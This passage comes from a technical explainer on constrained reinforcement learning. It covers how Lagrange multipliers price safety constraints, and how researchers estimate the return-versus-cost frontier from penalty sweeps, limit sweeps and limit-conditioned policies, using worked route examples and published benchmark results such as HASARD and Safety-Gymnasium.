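The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that touches the frontier at d and never passes below it. If the frontier has a single slope at d, the line must have the same slope, so λ* is the marginal price of safety. In the route example at a limit of 25, λ* is 2 points of return per unit of cost. Because V(∞) is 100, this is also 2 percentage points of price per unit of cost.

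*CLAUSE* (2025) applies this interpretation outside robotics, to an AI agent that answers questions by searching a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) under budgets for graph size, delay and text processed. It describes the multiplier on delay as the accuracy gained by allowing one more interaction step on average. This is exact only for very small changes in the budget. For a whole extra step, the inequality makes the multiplier an upper bound on the gain, because the frontier may flatten within that step.

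The multiplier can be quite misleading for larger changes in the limit. At a limit of 35, λ* is 0.286, so a designer who tightens the limit to 25 might expect to lose 2.9 points of return. The actual loss is 11.4, because the slope changes at 30. Using the multiplier at 25 instead overestimates the loss as 2 × 10 = 20 points. Applying the inequality from each end shows that the true loss always lies between these two predictions.

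The same inequality shows why strict feasibility matters. If some policy π_s has a cost of d − m, which leaves a margin of m below the limit, then

λ* ≤ (V(d) − J_R(π_s)) / m

At a limit of 25, the long route leaves a margin of 20, so λ* is at most (70 − 30)/20 = 2, which is its exact value. Singh and colleagues derive a similar bound from the range of possible rewards and use it to limit how much return an agent can lose when the designer tightens the limits slightly. As the limit approaches the infeasible range, the margin shrinks towards zero and the bound becomes useless. The slope still stays finite in a finite problem, but it can be infinite when there are infinitely many policies. For example, if V(d) were √d, the slope at zero would be infinite and no multiplier would exist there.

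### At a kink

At a limit of 30, the route example has no single marginal price. Tightening the limit by one unit lowers the best return by 2 points, while loosening it by one raises the return by only 0.286. Any λ between these values makes the middle route the best choice and gives D(λ) = 80 = V(30). An algorithm could therefore converge to any of them and still have the right policy.

Liang (2026), in *Multiplier Sensitivity in Isoperimetric Optimal Control*, states the general rule for concave frontiers. The frontier has a single slope at a given limit exactly when there is one optimal multiplier. Where there are several, they correspond to all the slopes of lines that touch the curve there without cutting through it. (Liang adds the constraint term to the objective instead of subtracting it, so those multipliers have the opposite sign.)

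Which multiplier to report depends on whether the limit is being loosened or tightened. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) is about the value of having more of a scarce resource, so it recommends the smallest multiplier as the tightest upper bound on that value. A designer considering making a robot safer needs the largest multiplier, which is 2 in the example. A concave curve has a single slope at almost every point, but in a finite problem the kinks occur at the costs of particular deterministic policies, so a designer who sets the limit to match a known policy's cost will be at a kink.

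Between the kinks, by contrast, the multiplier is unique but does not determine the policy. At a limit of 25 and λ = 2, return minus λ times cost is 20 for the middle route, the long route and every mixture of the two, even though the middle route alone breaks the limit. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, warn that recovering the optimal policy can be difficult for this reason even when λ* is known. The same ambiguity restricts what a sweep of the multiplier can recover.

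### Agents that may not randomise

Much of the frontier depends on random choice. In the route example, at a limit of 65, the robot has a cost of 100 in about half of its episodes. Keeping every episode under 65 would require the middle route, which would raise the price of safety from 10 to 20 per cent.

If the robot must keep to one route, its best return is 30 for limits from 5 to just under 30, 80 from 30 to just under 100, and 100 from there on. At a limit of 30, the price is 20 per cent whether or not the robot can randomise. At a limit of 29, a robot that can randomise takes the middle route 96 per cent of the time and earns 78, so its price is 22 per cent. A robot that must keep to one route has to take the long one, which raises its price to 70 per cent.

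This jump can't be predicted from the multiplier. At a limit of 29, the lowest bound, reached at λ = 2, is still 78, but the best deterministic return is 30, so the duality gap is 48 points. On the flat parts, the best return doesn't change with the limit. Tightening the limit from 90 to 40 doesn't lower the return, because the robot uses the middle route throughout.

Rozada and colleagues note that acting at random is often unacceptable in practice, particularly where safety is critical. Ruling out randomness also makes the problem much harder to solve. McMahan (2025) states in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard with even one constraint, which means that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. With two constraints, even finding a deterministic policy that meets them is NP-hard. *Linear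 programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022), which covers agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings, restricts them to deterministic policies by adding yes-or-no variables to the linear programme. This programme takes much longer to solve, and its solution often has a lower expected reward.

The jumps shrink or vanish in many realistic tasks. Rozada and colleagues use the result that deterministic policies are as good as random ones when no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. The attainable combinations of return and cost then form a convex set again, and the duality gap is zero. The agent can base its choices on small variations in its surroundings instead of choosing at random. If the robot's starting position varied continuously along a line, for instance, the robot could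 take the long route from the leftmost 4 per cent of positions and the middle route from all the others. Rozada and colleagues consider the condition on state probabilities mild because continuous random disturbances usually affect physical systems.

Even without such variation, the robot could follow a fixed schedule of one long trip after every 24 middle ones, with an average cost of 29 and an average return of 78. This schedule satisfies the constraint without randomness, but the cost is still 30 in 24 of every 25 episodes. A designer who finds that unacceptable objects to limiting only the average cost.

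### Easy and hard starting points

A limit on average cost also pools different starting situations. Suppose that half of a robot's episodes begin in an easy layout and half in a hard one, and that the robot can drive carefully or fast in each:

| Layout | Careful: return | Careful: cost | Fast: return | Fast: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Hard | 50 | 40 | 100 | 90 |

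Without a limit, the robot always drives fast and earns 100. Under a limit of 25, its best policy is to drive fast in easy layouts and carefully in hard ones. The average cost is then (10 + 40)/2 = 25, the average return is 75, and the price of safety is 25 per cent. But the robot gives up nothing in easy layouts and half its return in hard ones, where its cost of 40 is still well over the limit. If the limit of 25 applied to each layout separately, it would be slack in easy layouts and infeasible in hard ones.

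Driving fast in the easy layouts first is the correct solution to the problem as stated. The Lagrangian has a single λ for both kinds of layout, so the robot accepts extra cost wherever it brings the most return. Driving fast gains 4 points of return per unit of cost in easy layouts and 1 point in hard ones.

The price therefore depends on the mix of layouts. If 80 per cent were easy, the robot could nearly always drive fast, and the price would be only 1 per cent. If 80 per cent were hard, the average cost would be 32 even if the robot always drove carefully, so the limit would be infeasible. The best policy can also depend on the mix. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the optimal policy depends on how often each state is the starting point. This cannot happen without a constraint, because some policy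 is then optimal from every state.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example that Moshe Haviv published in 1996. An agent may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time, on average, in bad states. It has a 50 per cent chance of ending up in a region where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise, it can choose between an option worth $10 a step and one worth $20 a step. The $20 option involves bad states only 10 per cent of the time, which is within the limit, but choosing it would bring the overall average to (20 + 10)/2 = 15 per cent. To keep the average at 12.5 per cent, the agent can spend at most 5 per cent of its time in bad states when it has a choice, so it has to take the $10 option.

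The pooling can also make the limit too lenient. Chong and colleagues describe a person who wants to be broke no more than 30 per cent of the time and has a small chance of winning a lottery. If that chance is below one in eleven, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because winning is so rare that going broke afterwards hardly affects the average.

Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold in every run instead of on average. That stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, but it makes Haviv's own problem infeasible, because half of all runs end up in the region with 20 per cent. Chong and colleagues recommend limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. Haviv's problem would then have a limit for each of the two options and none for the region that the agent cannot avoid, which allows the $20 option. The robot with two kinds of layout would have a separate limit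 for each, so V and the price of safety would both be functions of two limits.

### When the frontier is not concave

Liang studies problems in which a controller steers a system continuously and some accumulated quantity, such as energy, must reach an exact total. Pontryagin's maximum principle, the classical theory, supplies a multiplier for this constraint, but Liang shows that interpreting the multiplier as a marginal value needs a separate argument. The principle is only a necessary condition for an optimum, and it doesn't ensure that V is concave or even has a slope. The best controls for two nearby totals may belong to completely different families. Liang proves that the multiplier is the marginal value when the system and the constraint are linear, the payoff is concave, and the controller could also reach totals above and below the required one.

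Ramirez and colleagues' problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε shows how the interpretation fails. With −cos x as the return, V(ε) = −√(1 − ε²), which bends upwards instead of downwards. At ε = 0.6, V is −0.8 and its slope is 0.75, but the multiplier that gives the lowest upper bound is 1. That bound is −0.4, which leaves a duality gap of 0.4. Extending a line from ε = 0.6 with the true slope doesn't give a valid upper bound, because it would put the value at ε = 1 at no more than −0.5, and the actual value there is 0.

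In some problems with a nonconvex constraint, the multiplier still gives the correct slope. Liang proves this for linear systems with a quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint, even in borderline cases where the usual formula for the controller fails.

Randomisation closes the gap in the cosine problem. Choosing x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 with probability 0.4 gives an average sine of 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4, which raises the objective from −0.8 to −0.4. A CMDP with randomised policies allows the same averaging, so its frontier is concave.

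A neural network can represent only some policies, and it may be unable to represent an average of two of them. Paternain and colleagues argue that the resulting loss is small if the network is flexible enough. If it can match the action probabilities of any policy to within a total error of ε in every state, its state-action frequencies differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, which a sufficiently flexible network can still make as small as desired. The result applies to the best policy the network can represent, which training may not find, and measured curves are not always concave.

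## Ways to trace the frontier

In a small problem with known probabilities, a linear programme gives V(d) exactly. For a simulated robot or a video game, researchers have to train agents and estimate the curve from the agents' returns and costs. They can vary the penalty weight, vary the limit, or train a single policy that receives the limit as an input.

### Sweeping the penalty weight

The simplest procedure keeps λ fixed during training:

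1. Choose a list of weights.
2. For each weight, train an agent to maximise the total of r_t − λc_t.
3. Run the trained agent for a number of evaluation episodes, and record its average return (without the penalty) and its average cost.
4. Repeat with several random seeds.

Each weight needs its own training runs, so ten weights with five seeds each require 50 runs. The designer also cannot choose the cost at which each point will fall.

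In the three-route example, the robot takes the direct route for any λ below 0.286, the middle route for any λ between 0.286 and 2, and the long route above that. A sweep of a thousand values of λ would still give only three points, at costs of 100, 30 and 5. With a limit of 25, a designer who picks the best single agent within the limit gets the long route, at a price of 70 per cent. The designer can reach the lowest possible price, 30 per cent, by keeping two of the trained agents and choosing between them at random. This takes no further training, so joining neighbouring points with straight lines is legitimate if the designer accepts the random choice.

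Sweeping the weight λ can miss the best option if the robot must keep to one route. Suppose there is a fourth route with a return of 50 and a cost of 20, which is the best choice under a cost limit of 25. The middle route scores higher than the fourth whenever λ is below 3, and the long route does whenever λ is above 1.33, so the fourth route doesn't score highest at any λ.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can enter either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Choosing between the two options with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. Suppose the agent instead maximizes a reward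 of 1 for each step at the base and w for each step in either region. If w is below 1, it returns to base every second step, so the regions average only a quarter of its time each, less than the required third. If w is above 1, it enters one region and never leaves. If w equals 1, every policy earns the same reward, so maximizing reward does not favor a policy that meets the requirements.

### The penalty sweep in HASARD

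Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, ran a sweep of this kind on six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only the screen. In Precipice Plunge it has to get to the bottom of a cave, and its cost is the health it loses in falls. In Remedy Rush it collects health items, and each harmful item it picks up has a cost of 1. They subtracted the cost from PPO's reward with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the published returns on the easiest level, with costs in brackets, next to those of PPO without a penalty:

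| Task | No penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7 (109.3) | 16.4 (9.1) | 3.9 (1.6) | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.6 (172.9) | 128.6 (92.2) | 42.3 (19.1) | 25.9 (6.0) | 17.6 (2.1) |
| Remedy Rush | 50.8 (52.4) | 94.9 (50.5) | 57.0 (23.1) | 18.3 (6.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 (41.1) | 109.6 (41.3) | 86.7 (33.2) | 64.8 (24.6) | 30.4 (8.6) |
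| Precipice Plunge | 243.4 (475.6) | 609.7 (408.4) | 441.6 (399.1) | 196.9 (2.3) | 203.5 (1.2) |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7 (14.3) | 35.3 (13.3) | 27.9 (10.3) | 18.4 (6.4) | 0.6 (0.2) |

At a penalty weight of 0.1, all six returns are higher than those of PPO without a penalty, which would make every price of safety negative. The most likely explanation is a bookkeeping error. If the code recovered the original reward by adding back the full cost regardless of the weight, each published return is too high by (1 − weight) × cost. Subtracting that amount gives 242.1 and 242.0 for the two smallest weights on Precipice Plunge, just under PPO's 243.4, and puts every return at 0.1 below PPO's. It does not change the returns at a weight of 1. This explanation is inferred, as the paper does not mention such an error.

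With the correction, the returns on Remedy Rush are 49.5, 45.5, 18.3 and about zero, so the prices are roughly 3, 10, 64 and 100 per cent. Doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1 raises the price from 10 to 64 per cent. The sweep has no point between costs of 0.03 and 6.03, but several constrained agents in the same benchmark ended up at a cost of about 5. One of them, a Lagrangian agent with a more elaborate multiplier update, earned 38.2 at a cost of 4.9, a price of 25 per cent. The penalised agent with a weight of 1 had a higher cost and earned less than half that return, so its 64 per cent price is largely due to a failure of training.

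On Precipice Plunge the gap is much wider, because cost falls from 399 to 2 as the weight rises from 0.5 to 1. Leaping down and taking the stairs are different strategies, and the sweep produced little in between.

The sweep is also hard to reproduce. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy also used a weight of 1 in their main experiments, where the agent earned a reward of 5.47 on Armament Burden at a cost of 3.67. In the sweep, it earned 0.13 at a cost of 0.10. The price of safety at the same weight on the same task is therefore either 43 or 99 per cent, and they do not explain the difference. More seeds might narrow it, but one run lasts 500 million steps and takes about two hours on their hardware, so four weights on six tasks with five seeds each would need 120 runs, or ten days on one machine.

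### Sweeping the limit

The designer can instead fix the cost limit d, train with an adaptive multiplier or another constrained method, and repeat for each limit on a list. This takes as many runs as a penalty sweep of equal length, but it lets the designer control where the points fall and place more of them where the curve seems to bend. With a Lagrangian method, the final multiplier also provides a rough check on the curve, since it should be close to the slope between neighbouring points.

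This procedure can in principle reach costs that no fixed weight produces, but the final policy may still miss them. In the route example with a limit of 25, λ rises and falls around 2. The best policy is the middle route when λ is slightly below 2 and the long route when it is slightly above. Averaged over training, the cost approaches 25 and the return approaches 70. But the policy kept when training stops either takes the middle route and breaks the limit, or takes the long route and has a return of 30.

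Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agent keeps updating its multipliers while it acts, its long-run behaviour meets the limits with probability one, and its return is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size and B bounds how far the reward for a requirement can be from its target at any step. The guarantee does not cover the policy at any single moment. They therefore train one policy that takes λ as an input and keep running the update rule after training. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that learn from recorded data, where the guaranteed solution is a probability distribution over policies. A neural network changes gradually and can represent a random choice between routes, so it may settle on a suitable mixture, but the update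 rule does not ensure this.

Swings in the multiplier add noise to every point. To damp them, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds two terms to the usual update rule, one for the current violation and one for how fast it is changing, as engineers do in cruise control. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still finds oscillations and frequent violations with both rules, and reports up to 74 per cent fewer violations with its own. The points with the smallest cost limits are likely to be the least reliable. Chemingui and colleagues call small limits severely under-studied and note that Lagrangian methods for recorded data often diverge or learn policies that get almost no reward.

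Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) included an early sweep of the cost limit in an appendix to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. The paper introduced FOCOPS, an algorithm that finds the best small change to the current policy, fits the network to it, and adjusts a multiplier much as PPO-Lagrangian does. They tested it on six simulated robots whose cost at each step is their speed. For each robot, they trained an unconstrained PPO agent for a million steps and set limits at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its cost. They report that FOCOPS, run with ten seeds per limit, learned to satisfy the constraint at all three levels.

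Setting each limit as a percentage of PPO's unconstrained cost makes the robots comparable. Half of PPO's cost was 20.14 for the humanoid and 151.99 for HalfCheetah, so its unconstrained costs were about 40 and 304. A limit of 50 for both would not restrict the humanoid's PPO agent, while HalfCheetah would have to cut its cost by about five-sixths. A limit of 50 per cent requires each robot to halve its cost, so a difference in the price of safety reflects a difference between the robots.

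The comparison depends on the choice of baseline, however. On HASARD's Armament Burden, unconstrained PPO has a cost of 109 and unconstrained TRPO a cost of 145, so "50 per cent" means a limit of 55 or 72 depending on which is the baseline. Relative limits also treat zero as the lowest attainable cost. If a task cannot be done at less than 40 per cent of the unconstrained cost, a limit of 25 per cent is infeasible for that task, though it may be easy to meet on another.

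### One policy for many limits

Training a separate agent for every cost limit is wasteful if the agents share most of their skills. Several recent methods train one policy that takes the limit as an input, so tracing the curve requires only one training run per seed and a batch of evaluation episodes at each limit. Most of these methods learn from previously recorded data.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a transformer, a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence. The training data label each step of a recorded episode with the total reward and total cost still to come in that episode. The network learns to predict the recorded action from these totals and the recent history. At test time the user supplies a target return and a target cost, and the program subtracts each reward and cost from them as it occurs. A robot that starts with a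 cost target of 25 and spends ten steps in hazards then acts on a target of 15. Training also gives more weight to recordings with high return and low cost, and adds a cost penalty with an adaptive multiplier. The penalty uses a reference cost level fixed in advance, so training does not treat all cost limits quite equally.

The policy can only imitate what is in the data, and someone can easily ask for a combination that hardly ever occurs there. The paper bounds the gap between target and result by a constant times

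ε(1/α + 2)H²

where H is the episode length, ε is the probability that a step turns out differently from the expected outcome, and α is the lowest probability, over starting states, that a recorded episode has exactly the requested return and cost. When α falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the middle factor rises from 12 to 1,002. With 1,000-step episodes H² is a million, so the bound is useful mainly as a warning, unless the environment is almost perfectly predictable. As printed, the inequality for cost also limits only how far spending falls below the target, which is the harmless direction.

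The achieved cost can be far above or below the requested limit. The paper reports each cost as a multiple of that limit, averaged over three limits. The average is 0.08 on HalfCheetah's speed-limit task and 2.46 on a task in which a car circles inside a boundary. An average can also hide a violation. For example, ratios of 1.5, 0.7 and 0.7 average 0.97, which counts as safe even though the agent exceeded one limit by 50%.

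The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) first ignores reward and estimates the lowest expected future cost of each action in each state. The policy then receives the remaining budget along with the state, and may choose only actions whose lowest expected future cost fits within that budget. During training, the method pairs each recorded step with randomly drawn budgets large enough to permit the recorded action, so the same step can be used to train the policy for many limits.

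In an unpredictable environment, simply subtracting costs from the budget can leave the agent stuck. Suppose that the budget is 20 and that an action leads, with equal probability, to a state where the lowest future cost is 4 or to one where it is 24. The average is 14, so the action is allowed, but in the unlucky case the agent has 20 left and needs 24. Brahmanage and Kumar instead carry forward the spare budget of 6. The new budget is 4 + 6 = 10 or 24 + 6 = 30, which averages 20 and always leaves at least one permitted action. (The full rule also accounts for the immediate cost and for discounting.)

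If the cost estimates are exact, every policy that follows this rule meets the limit on average. The rule may exclude other policies that meet the limit, so the curve it traces can lie below the true frontier. In a small grid world where a linear programme gave the optimum, the return was slightly below optimal, and the gap disappeared as the environment became predictable. On 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks with estimated costs, the agents' costs averaged 57 per cent of the requested limit. Costs under CCAC, another method that takes the limit as an input, averaged 318 per cent in the same comparison.

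A curve traced with a single policy tends to look smooth because neighbouring limits use the same network weights. But if the policy never learned a good cautious strategy, it will do badly at every tight limit, and the curve will show a high price of safety there without visible scatter. Training separate agents at a few of those limits would expose the problem.

### From runs to a curve

All these procedures produce a set of points that the researcher has to turn into a curve. The usual first step is to average the return and the cost over seeds, which is reliable only if the seeds have similar costs. Suppose two agents in the route example are on the frontier, one with a cost of 5 and a return of 30, the other with a cost of 55 and a return of 87. Their average is a return of about 59 at a cost of 30, where the frontier is at 80. The price at 30 then appears to be 41 per cent, although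 the lowest possible price is 20 per cent. Because the frontier is concave, averaging agents with different costs can only put the point on the curve or below it. Averaging can also make a limit of 30 look satisfied when one of the two agents is far over it. Plotting every seed separately avoids both problems.

The researcher then drops dominated points. A point is dominated if another agent earned at least as much reward at no greater cost and did strictly better on one of the two. In HASARD's sweep on Precipice Plunge, the agent with a penalty weight of 2 had a lower cost than the agent with a weight of 1 and earned more reward. A perfectly trained agent could not earn more under a heavier penalty, so the point at a weight of 1 reflects poor training and does not belong on an estimate of the frontier. If random mixtures of agents are acceptable, the researcher can also drop any point that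 lies below a line between two others.

Keeping only the best points introduces a bias, because some agents were just lucky in their evaluation episodes. For each of six robots, for example, Zhang, Vuong and Ross took the FOCOPS agent with the highest return among the seeds that met the cost limit at the end of training, and retested it on ten new random seeds. The average cost was then above the limit for three of the six robots, though the excess was clearly larger than the uncertainty only for the humanoid, at 21.6 against a limit of 20.1. Retesting every selected agent on fresh episodes would remove this bias from the final curve.

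Some researchers may then want to fit a smooth curve. If the curve can bend upwards, it may imply that the marginal price of safety drops as the limit falls, which is impossible for the true frontier of a CMDP with randomised policies. Requiring the curve to be concave prevents this, but smoothing also rounds off kinks, such as the one at a cost of 30 in the route example. The frontier has a different marginal price on each side of a kink, and the smooth curve replaces the two with a single wrong one.

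### Requested and achieved cost

The horizontal axis can show the limit that the designer requested or the cost that the agent achieved. The choice can change the price considerably. Suppose that two algorithms, one lax and one cautious, both learn policies on the frontier of the route example but miss their limits by five units:

| Algorithm | Requested limit | Achieved cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
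| Lax | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Lax | 20 | 25 | 70 |
| Cautious | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Cautious | 30 | 25 | 70 |

The unconstrained return is 100. When return is plotted against the requested limit, the price at a limit of 20 is 30 per cent for the lax algorithm and 50 per cent for the cautious one. When return is plotted against achieved cost, both algorithms have points at 15 and 25. The line between these points gives a return of 60 at a cost of 20, so the price is 40 per cent for both algorithms, which is also the lowest possible price at that cost.

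Achieved cost is therefore the better axis for estimating the frontier. The requested limit is suited to predicting what happens when someone gives a particular algorithm a limit of 20. They would lose half the return with the cautious algorithm and get an unsafe agent from the lax one, and a plot against achieved cost doesn't show either result.

Plotting return against the requested limit instead of the achieved cost can also affect how algorithms rank. In the FOCOPS experiments on HalfCheetah, with a limit of 151.99, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1,622 and FOCOPS 1,612. A plot against the limit would show TRPO-Lagrangian as slightly better, but would not show that its cost was 164.9, about 9 per cent over the limit, while that of FOCOPS was 152.4. Zhang, Vuong and Ross report the limit, achieved cost and return with confidence intervals, so a reader can draw either plot.

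Achieved cost is an estimate, and a small error in it can noticeably change the measured price of safety where the frontier is steep. In the route example, an error of 3 in the measured cost shifts the price by 6 percentage points when the limit is below 30, even if the return is exactly right.

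## Frontiers measured on eight benchmark tasks

Spoor and colleagues swept the multiplier λ on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and plotted the trained agents' return against their achieved cost. The first version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), covered four tasks and plotted return and cost against λ. The March 2026 revision, retitled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, doubled the number of tasks and added the estimated frontiers.

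### Tasks and runs

Four of the tasks use Safety Gym's Point robot. In PointGoal it drives to a series of goals on a floor with eight hazards, according to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation page *Goal*. In PointButton it must touch the correct button while avoiding hazards and moving objects called gremlins, and in PointPush it pushes a box to a goal. In PointCircle it earns reward for driving fast around a circle and incurs a cost when it leaves the area between two walls. Episodes last 1,000 steps in the first three tasks and 500 in PointCircle, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle*. A limit of 25 therefore allows 5 per cent of steps to be unsafe in PointCircle, twice the share in PointGoal.

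The other four tasks use simulated robots with legs: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The robots earn more reward by moving faster, but each step above a speed threshold has a cost of 1. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, the threshold is half the highest speed that a PPO agent reached after a million training steps. Hopper's threshold rose from 0.373 in the previous version of the task to 0.740 in the current one, so an agent with a cost of 25 in one version could have a very different cost in the other.

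For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ between 0.1 and 10, each about 21 per cent larger than the one before. They ran ten seeds per value, with 35 million steps per run. They used the resulting curve of cost against λ to find λ*, the multiplier at which the average cost equals a given limit. At two limits per task, they then compared keeping λ fixed at λ* with two rules that adjust λ during training. The limits were 25 and 10 for the Point tasks, and 25 and 400 for the legged robots. Gymnasium's *Hopper* caps an episode at 1,000 steps, so a limit of 400 lets Hopper break the speed threshold in 40 per cent of a full episode.

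That makes 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs. Each took about 23 core-hours, so the whole study would take a 16-core computer 148 days.

The revised sweep has no runs at λ = 0, which would be plain PPO. (The first version did include zero.) It therefore has no unconstrained baseline and does not give the price of safety at any single limit. It can still show how the price changes between limits, since the baseline cancels:

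(V(∞) − V(10)) − (V(∞) − V(25)) = V(25) − V(10)

The published returns and costs are averages over the last 5 per cent of training, or 1.75 million steps. The policy keeps changing during those steps, so the averages can hide swings in cost around the limit.

### Gradient ascent and PID updates

One of the two update rules is the basic Lagrangian rule with step size η, which Spoor and colleagues call gradient ascent. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the OmniSafe library they used, warns that for this rule a large starting value or step size can lead to low reward, and a small one to constraint violations.

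The other is Stooke and colleagues' PID rule, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. At each update the algorithm computes:

1. the violation, ξ = J_C(π) − d
2. the running total of violations, I ← max(0, I + ξ)
3. the rise in cost since the previous measurement, ∂ = max(0, J_C(π) − J_C(previous π))
4. the new multiplier, λ = max(0, K_P ξ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The designer chooses the weights K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_D at zero, only the integral term is left, and the rule is gradient ascent again. Stooke and colleagues point out that gradient ascent is integral control, which is known to oscillate when badly tuned. The multiplier keeps growing while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit and then pushes the cost well below the limit.

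The proportional term counteracts this. Suppose the limit is 25, K_I is 0.01, K_P is 0.02 and the average cost falls from 65 to 15 over four updates:

| Cost | Violation | Integral term | Proportional term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 45 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 15 | −10 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

With the integral term alone, λ would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 while the cost was falling, but with the proportional term added, it starts at 1.2 and falls as the violation shrinks. The derivative term can raise λ before any violation occurs. With K_D at 0.03 and no accumulated violations, if the cost rises from 10 to 20, which is still within the limit, the derivative term is 0.3 and the proportional term is −0.1, so λ becomes 0.2.

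Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term damped the swings in cost on several Safety Gym tasks. A large step size K_I for the multiplier λ also removed them, but it made λ jump between extremes and lowered the final return. The step size can therefore change the measured price of safety.

Spoor and colleagues tested PID at only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term (K_D = 0). They describe this as the most common configuration in practice and accept that other settings need testing. The proportional term can hardly have had much effect, because when K_P equals K_I it only counts the latest violation a second time. In the examples for which Stooke and colleagues give both weights, K_P is 100 times K_I. By the published formulas, the tested PID rule also changes λ very slowly. A violation of 20 raises λ by about 0.004 under PID, compared with 0.7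 under gradient ascent with the study's η of 0.035. The comparison is therefore mostly between a fast and a slow integral rule, and PID with a stronger proportional term might do better.

### Three shapes

Spoor and colleagues pick out three patterns in the slopes of the estimated frontiers.

On PointCircle, return rises steeply with cost up to about 20 steps outside the walls, and only slightly beyond that. The reward is the robot's speed around the centre divided by 1 plus its distance from the circle, so driving half a unit inside the circle loses a third of the reward at the same speed. To keep the last few steps inside the walls, the robot presumably needs a wider margin or a slower turn, either of which reduces its reward.

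PointButton's curve is close to a straight line. Raising the limit by one unit of cost adds about the same amount of return whether the limit is strict or loose, so a designer who knew the price at two limits could estimate it at others by proportion.

Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300. The second steep part is surprising because the true frontier is concave.

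The positions of these bends are approximate because the curves are smoothed averages over ten seeds, and the spread between seeds is wide. On PointPush and Hopper, return even rises slightly with λ over short ranges, which Spoor and colleagues suspect comes from smoothing over very different seeds.

New runs at λ* also show that the curves only roughly predict cost. With λ chosen to give a cost of 25, agents had costs of just 6.3 on Hopper, 3.0 on Walker2d, 4.8 on HalfCheetah and 4.75 on PointCircle. A designer who used the smoothed curve to choose a fixed penalty would have had a much more cautious robot than intended on all four tasks.

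### What moving the limit does

On PointGoal, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return under gradient ascent from 22.83 to 6.62, a loss of 71 per cent. The tighter limit allowed the robot only 15 fewer steps in hazards, or 1.5 per cent of the episode. For illustration, if an unconstrained agent earned 27 points, the price of safety would be 15 per cent at a limit of 25 and 75 per cent at a limit of 10.

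The true loss may be somewhat smaller. On PointGoal, all three methods exceeded the limit of 25 on average, so some of the 22.83 points came from exceeding it. An agent that stayed within 25 would probably have earned a little less reward, and so would have lost less when the limit dropped to 10.

For the legged robots, the cost limit increased from 25 to 400, a factor of 16. The next table gives each method's average return, with the average cost in brackets and standard deviations after ±.

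| Robot and limit | Fixed λ* | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 ± 604 (6.3 ± 6.3) | 1,683 ± 38 (24.5 ± 6.2) | 1,444 ± 510 (26.6 ± 15.7) |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 ± 623 (428.9 ± 198.8) | 1,683 ± 141 (357.8 ± 35.0) | 1,713 ± 160 (347.5 ± 45.0) |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 ± 61 (3.0 ± 3.8) | 3,128 ± 77 (22.6 ± 5.6) | 3,132 ± 82 (29.8 ± 12.7) |
| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334 ± 1,189 (410.2 ± 318.6) | 3,400 ± 418 (381.7 ± 59.0) | 4,089 ± 611 (417.8 ± 25.4) |
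| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862 ± 67 (4.8 ± 3.0) | 2,746 ± 541 (22.3 ± 15.1) | 2,965 ± 87 (16.8 ± 28.3) |
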